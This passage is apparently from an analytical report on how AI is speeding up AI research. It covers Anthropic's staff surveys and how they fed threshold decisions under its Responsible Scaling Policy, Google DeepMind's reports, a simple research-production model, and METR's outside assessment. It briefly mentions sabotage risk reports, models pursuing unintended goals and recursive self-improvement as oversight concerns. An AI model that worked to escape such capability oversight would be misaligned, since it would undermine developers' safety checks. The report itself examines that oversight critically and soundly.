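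More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Much like the physicists, they tended to keep design decisions and anything that needed taste for themselves. A security engineer described one of Claude's solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior colleague might propose, because only an experienced person would see the problem with it.

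Staff disagreed about whether they liked the change. One had found that he enjoyed the result of writing code rather than the writing itself. Another, who had programmed for 25 years, called the change the end of an era. Some senior engineers missed being asked the questions that junior colleagues now took to Claude. One person said it felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job".

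### The surveys in the system cards

Anthropic publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a survey of 18 technical staff, most of them from the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, kept notes and transcripts, and then estimated how much it helped. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar survey with a different mix of people and a different question about replacing researchers.

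| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of system card | November 2025 | February 2026 |
| Staff asked | 18 | 16 |
| Who they were | Mostly very heavy users of Claude Code | **Changed:** a wider mix, including infrastructure and maintenance staff |
| Question about replacement | Can the model completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | **Changed:** is it more likely than not that, with three months of better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher? |
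| Median productivity gain | 100% | 100% |
| Mean productivity gain | 220% | 152% |
| Range | Not given | 30% to 700% |
| Thought it could replace an entry-level researcher | 0 | 5 at first, 0 after Anthropic contacted them again |

The medians could be equal even if one model was more helpful. Heavy users probably gain more than their colleagues, and the sample that rated the better model may have included a smaller share of them.

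The August study illustrates how much the sample matters. Of its 132 respondents, 14%, or about 18 people, reported gains of more than 100%. If Anthropic had surveyed only those 18, the median would have been higher than in November, even though those respondents used older models.

The means are even less reliable, because a few very large estimates dominate them. At least one person reported a gain of 700% from Opus 4.6, and without that answer the mean would fall from 152% to about 115%. For Opus 4.5, the mean was 220% even though nine of the 18 people reported gains below 100%. The other nine must have averaged more than 340%, which means they believed they were getting, on average, more than 4.4 times as much done as they otherwise would.

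None of the 16 people in the second group thought the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the previous step, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. Their answers are a better guide to progress between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 than a comparison of the two groups, because each person compared the models on their own work, so differences between the samples can't affect the result.

Most of Anthropic's automated tests agree that the step was modest, though one of them shows a large improvement:

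| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Small AI research projects, overall score | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Hard programming problems solved, out of 45 | 21 | 21.2 |
| Complex tests passed by a compiler the model wrote | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| Best speed-up of a program that trains a small language model | 16.5 | 34 |

The ratings also reflect the software used with the model. Most of the 18 people in the first survey would rather have lost access to Opus 4.5 than to Claude Code, which they could have kept using with an older model. Anthropic therefore concluded that the software contributed most to the gain.

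### How the answers affected safety decisions

Anthropic uses these surveys to help decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what models can do. The threshold, called AI R&D-4, is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic must argue that it has identified the risks of the model pursuing unintended goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic must also meet a security standard for the model, which Opus 4.5 already had.

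Anthropic used to rule out this threshold with automated tests, since a model that fails short research tasks can't do a researcher's whole job. But Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on the set of small research projects, and Anthropic could rule out the threshold only for scores below 0.6, so the company surveyed its staff. It decided to treat the survey as evidence that the model had not reached the threshold if fewer than half of the respondents thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median productivity was less than three times what it would otherwise be.

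Opus 4.5 stayed within both limits because nobody answered yes and the median was twice the usual productivity. It would have exceeded the second limit if Anthropic had used the mean, which was 3.2 times the usual productivity (a gain of 220%).

By February 2026 Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, and Anthropic based its decision primarily on the survey of 16 people. Three thought the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher after three months of better tools, and two thought it already could. Some of these five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Its summary of the results gives the figure as 0 of 16.

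The odd answers were a good reason to ask again, but Anthropic does not describe any follow-up with the 11 people who had answered no, some of whom may have been imagining a harder threshold than the real one. Following up only with people who gave one of the two answers can move the total in only one direction. The same problem arose when physicists corrected TheoPhysEval's answers only where they differed from GPT-6 Astra's.

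The follow-up probably did not change the decision. Five out of 16 is 31%, so even the original answers would have stayed within the limits that Anthropic set for Opus 4.5. It had set no limits in advance for Opus 4.6. Anthropic described its case as "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also had supporting evidence from records of real work, in which Opus 4.6 had failed a significant number of tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

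Whether a model crossed the threshold also mattered less by then. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, even if the model didn't cross the threshold. It wrote one for Opus 4.6.

Several of Anthropic's later judgements compare one model with another. Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart of Fable 5, remained "well below" its human engineers at automated AI research, and that METR's testing was consistent with this. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that that model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Such comparisons save work, but a mistake about the strongest model would carry over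 to judgements of the models compared with it.

Outside testers face similar difficulties. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's tests of public models and conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. As tests saturate, companies may have to rely more on staff opinions, although METR's trial of early-2025 tools showed that such opinions can be very wrong.

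### What could distort the answers

With only 16 or 18 people, replacing two or three participants can noticeably change the result. Choosing heavy users makes the productivity estimates too high for the company as a whole, but people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. In the larger study, 68 of the 132 answers came from staff who responded to a general post, and 64 came from the 207 people the researchers messaged directly. Selection effects are likely in both groups.

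The staff also had reasons to lean one way or the other. Anthropic sells Claude, so its employees may want to report large gains, and in the August study Anthropic knew who had given each answer. On the question of replacement, they have a commercial reason to say no, because a yes would bring new obligations and perhaps delay a release. But many people join Anthropic because they worry about the dangers of AI, and they may want to raise the alarm early. Others may be reluctant to conclude that a machine can do a colleague's job.

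Staff reported large gains from Opus 4.6 but did not think it could replace a researcher. This result would be the most convenient one for the company, but honest respondents would also report it about a model that is very good at short tasks and poor at long ones. The comments support the second explanation. Staff wrote that the model sometimes finished a week's worth of entry-level work in less than a day with some help, but that it lacked taste, lost track of large codebases and struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new.

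None of the surveys had a control group, so the estimates rely on staff correctly judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic argues that its staff may avoid the error developers made in METR's trial because they don't give Claude the kinds of task that slowed those developers down, such as tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge of a large project. This argument is weak because METR's developers were also free to do any task without AI.

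Anthropic also reports that the number of code changes its engineers completed per day rose by 67% when its engineering teams adopted Claude Code. That count doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it can rise if people split their work into smaller changes or make trivial fixes. The comparison is also between two periods rather than two groups, so other changes at the company could have contributed.

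Anthropic could make a fair comparison by randomly assigning staff to the newest model or the previous one, as METR did in its pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. Staff wouldn't have to work without AI for a month, which few would agree to do.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that it might fail.

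An intern is an easier standard to meet than the entry-level researcher Anthropic uses. Interns usually spend a few months on a project that someone else has defined, and their supervisors expect to help. Anthropic's staff wrote that Opus 4.6 could finish a week of work in a day "with some human handholding", which arguably makes it close to an intern already, although none of those staff ended up believing that it could replace an entry-level researcher.

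OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the target month, but a large improvement over earlier models doesn't show that Astra can do an intern's job. In a convincing demonstration, the model and a group of interns would do the same projects with the same amount of supervision, and researchers would judge the results without knowing who produced them.

### Google DeepMind's steady progress

Google's own records appear to show rapid automation of its coding. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, and human developers reviewed it. Developers and agents also completed one complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier.

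Even so, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research from start to finish. It finds that AI is automating some parts of the research but people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that Google DeepMind's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

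The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much human work it replaces. If every change used to take the same time, and the 12% that no longer need a person now take people no time, coding would be only 1.14 times as fast (1/0.88). AI also saves time on many of the other changes, but a developer still has to decide what the code should do and check that it does.

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic about AI's role. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps design, train and debug its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He also linked it to faster model releases.

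His statement doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. A laboratory can release models more often without each one being a bigger improvement. AI's help can also be a major factor even if progress hasn't sped up, because progress might have slowed without it. The report is better evidence about the pace of progress because it uses an index and records of code changes, whereas "a major factor" could describe almost any amount of help. But Google has its own reason to find no acceleration, since rapid automation of AI research is one of the risks this safety report assesses.

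### How individual gains can leave overall progress unchanged

The partial speed-up formula supplies part of the explanation, since faster coding does little for the parts of a researcher's job that AI leaves alone. AI companies face a further limit in computing power. Researchers who write experiments twice as fast still have to share the same chips to run them. A simple model of a laboratory's research is

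R = Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ

Here R is how fast research gets done, L is the amount of work the staff do, C is the computing power available, and a is the relative importance of the staff's work. Suppose a is 0.4. If AI doubles the amount of work the staff do and computing power stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of 2⁰·⁴, or about 1.32. With the 50% gain that Anthropic's staff reported in August 2025, the factor would be about 1.18.

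Research also gets harder as researchers use up the easy improvements. If each new model takes 10% more research than the last, the extra work cancels the speed-up of 1.32 after three models, because 1.1³ is about 1.33. New models would then arrive at the old rate. An outsider would see steady progress, while the staff could truthfully say that they were getting twice as much done and that the company would have slowed down without AI.

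These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to find. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* argues that the existing data, mostly benchmarks, may not reflect how much AI automates in practice. It proposes that companies track how researchers divide their time and the share of the research budget spent on capital, such as computing equipment. For example, if staff were spending more of their day waiting for experiments to run, that would suggest computing power had become the bottleneck.

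### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside assessment of Anthropic reached a different conclusion from Google DeepMind's assessment of itself. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually good access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main result, which is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval about 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

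If AI accounts for just over half of the extra progress, it has raised the pace to a little over 1.5 times the old one. At the bottom of the interval, the pace would be about 1.15 times the old one. Google DeepMind might not have noticed an effect that small in its own index, so the two companies' experiences could be more similar than they look. At the middle of the interval, their experiences would be hard to reconcile unless AI helps Anthropic's research more than Google DeepMind's.

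METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against the simple model above, at least for Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also thinks METR's findings are consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic have said about themselves.

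Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on the removed evidence. It also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.
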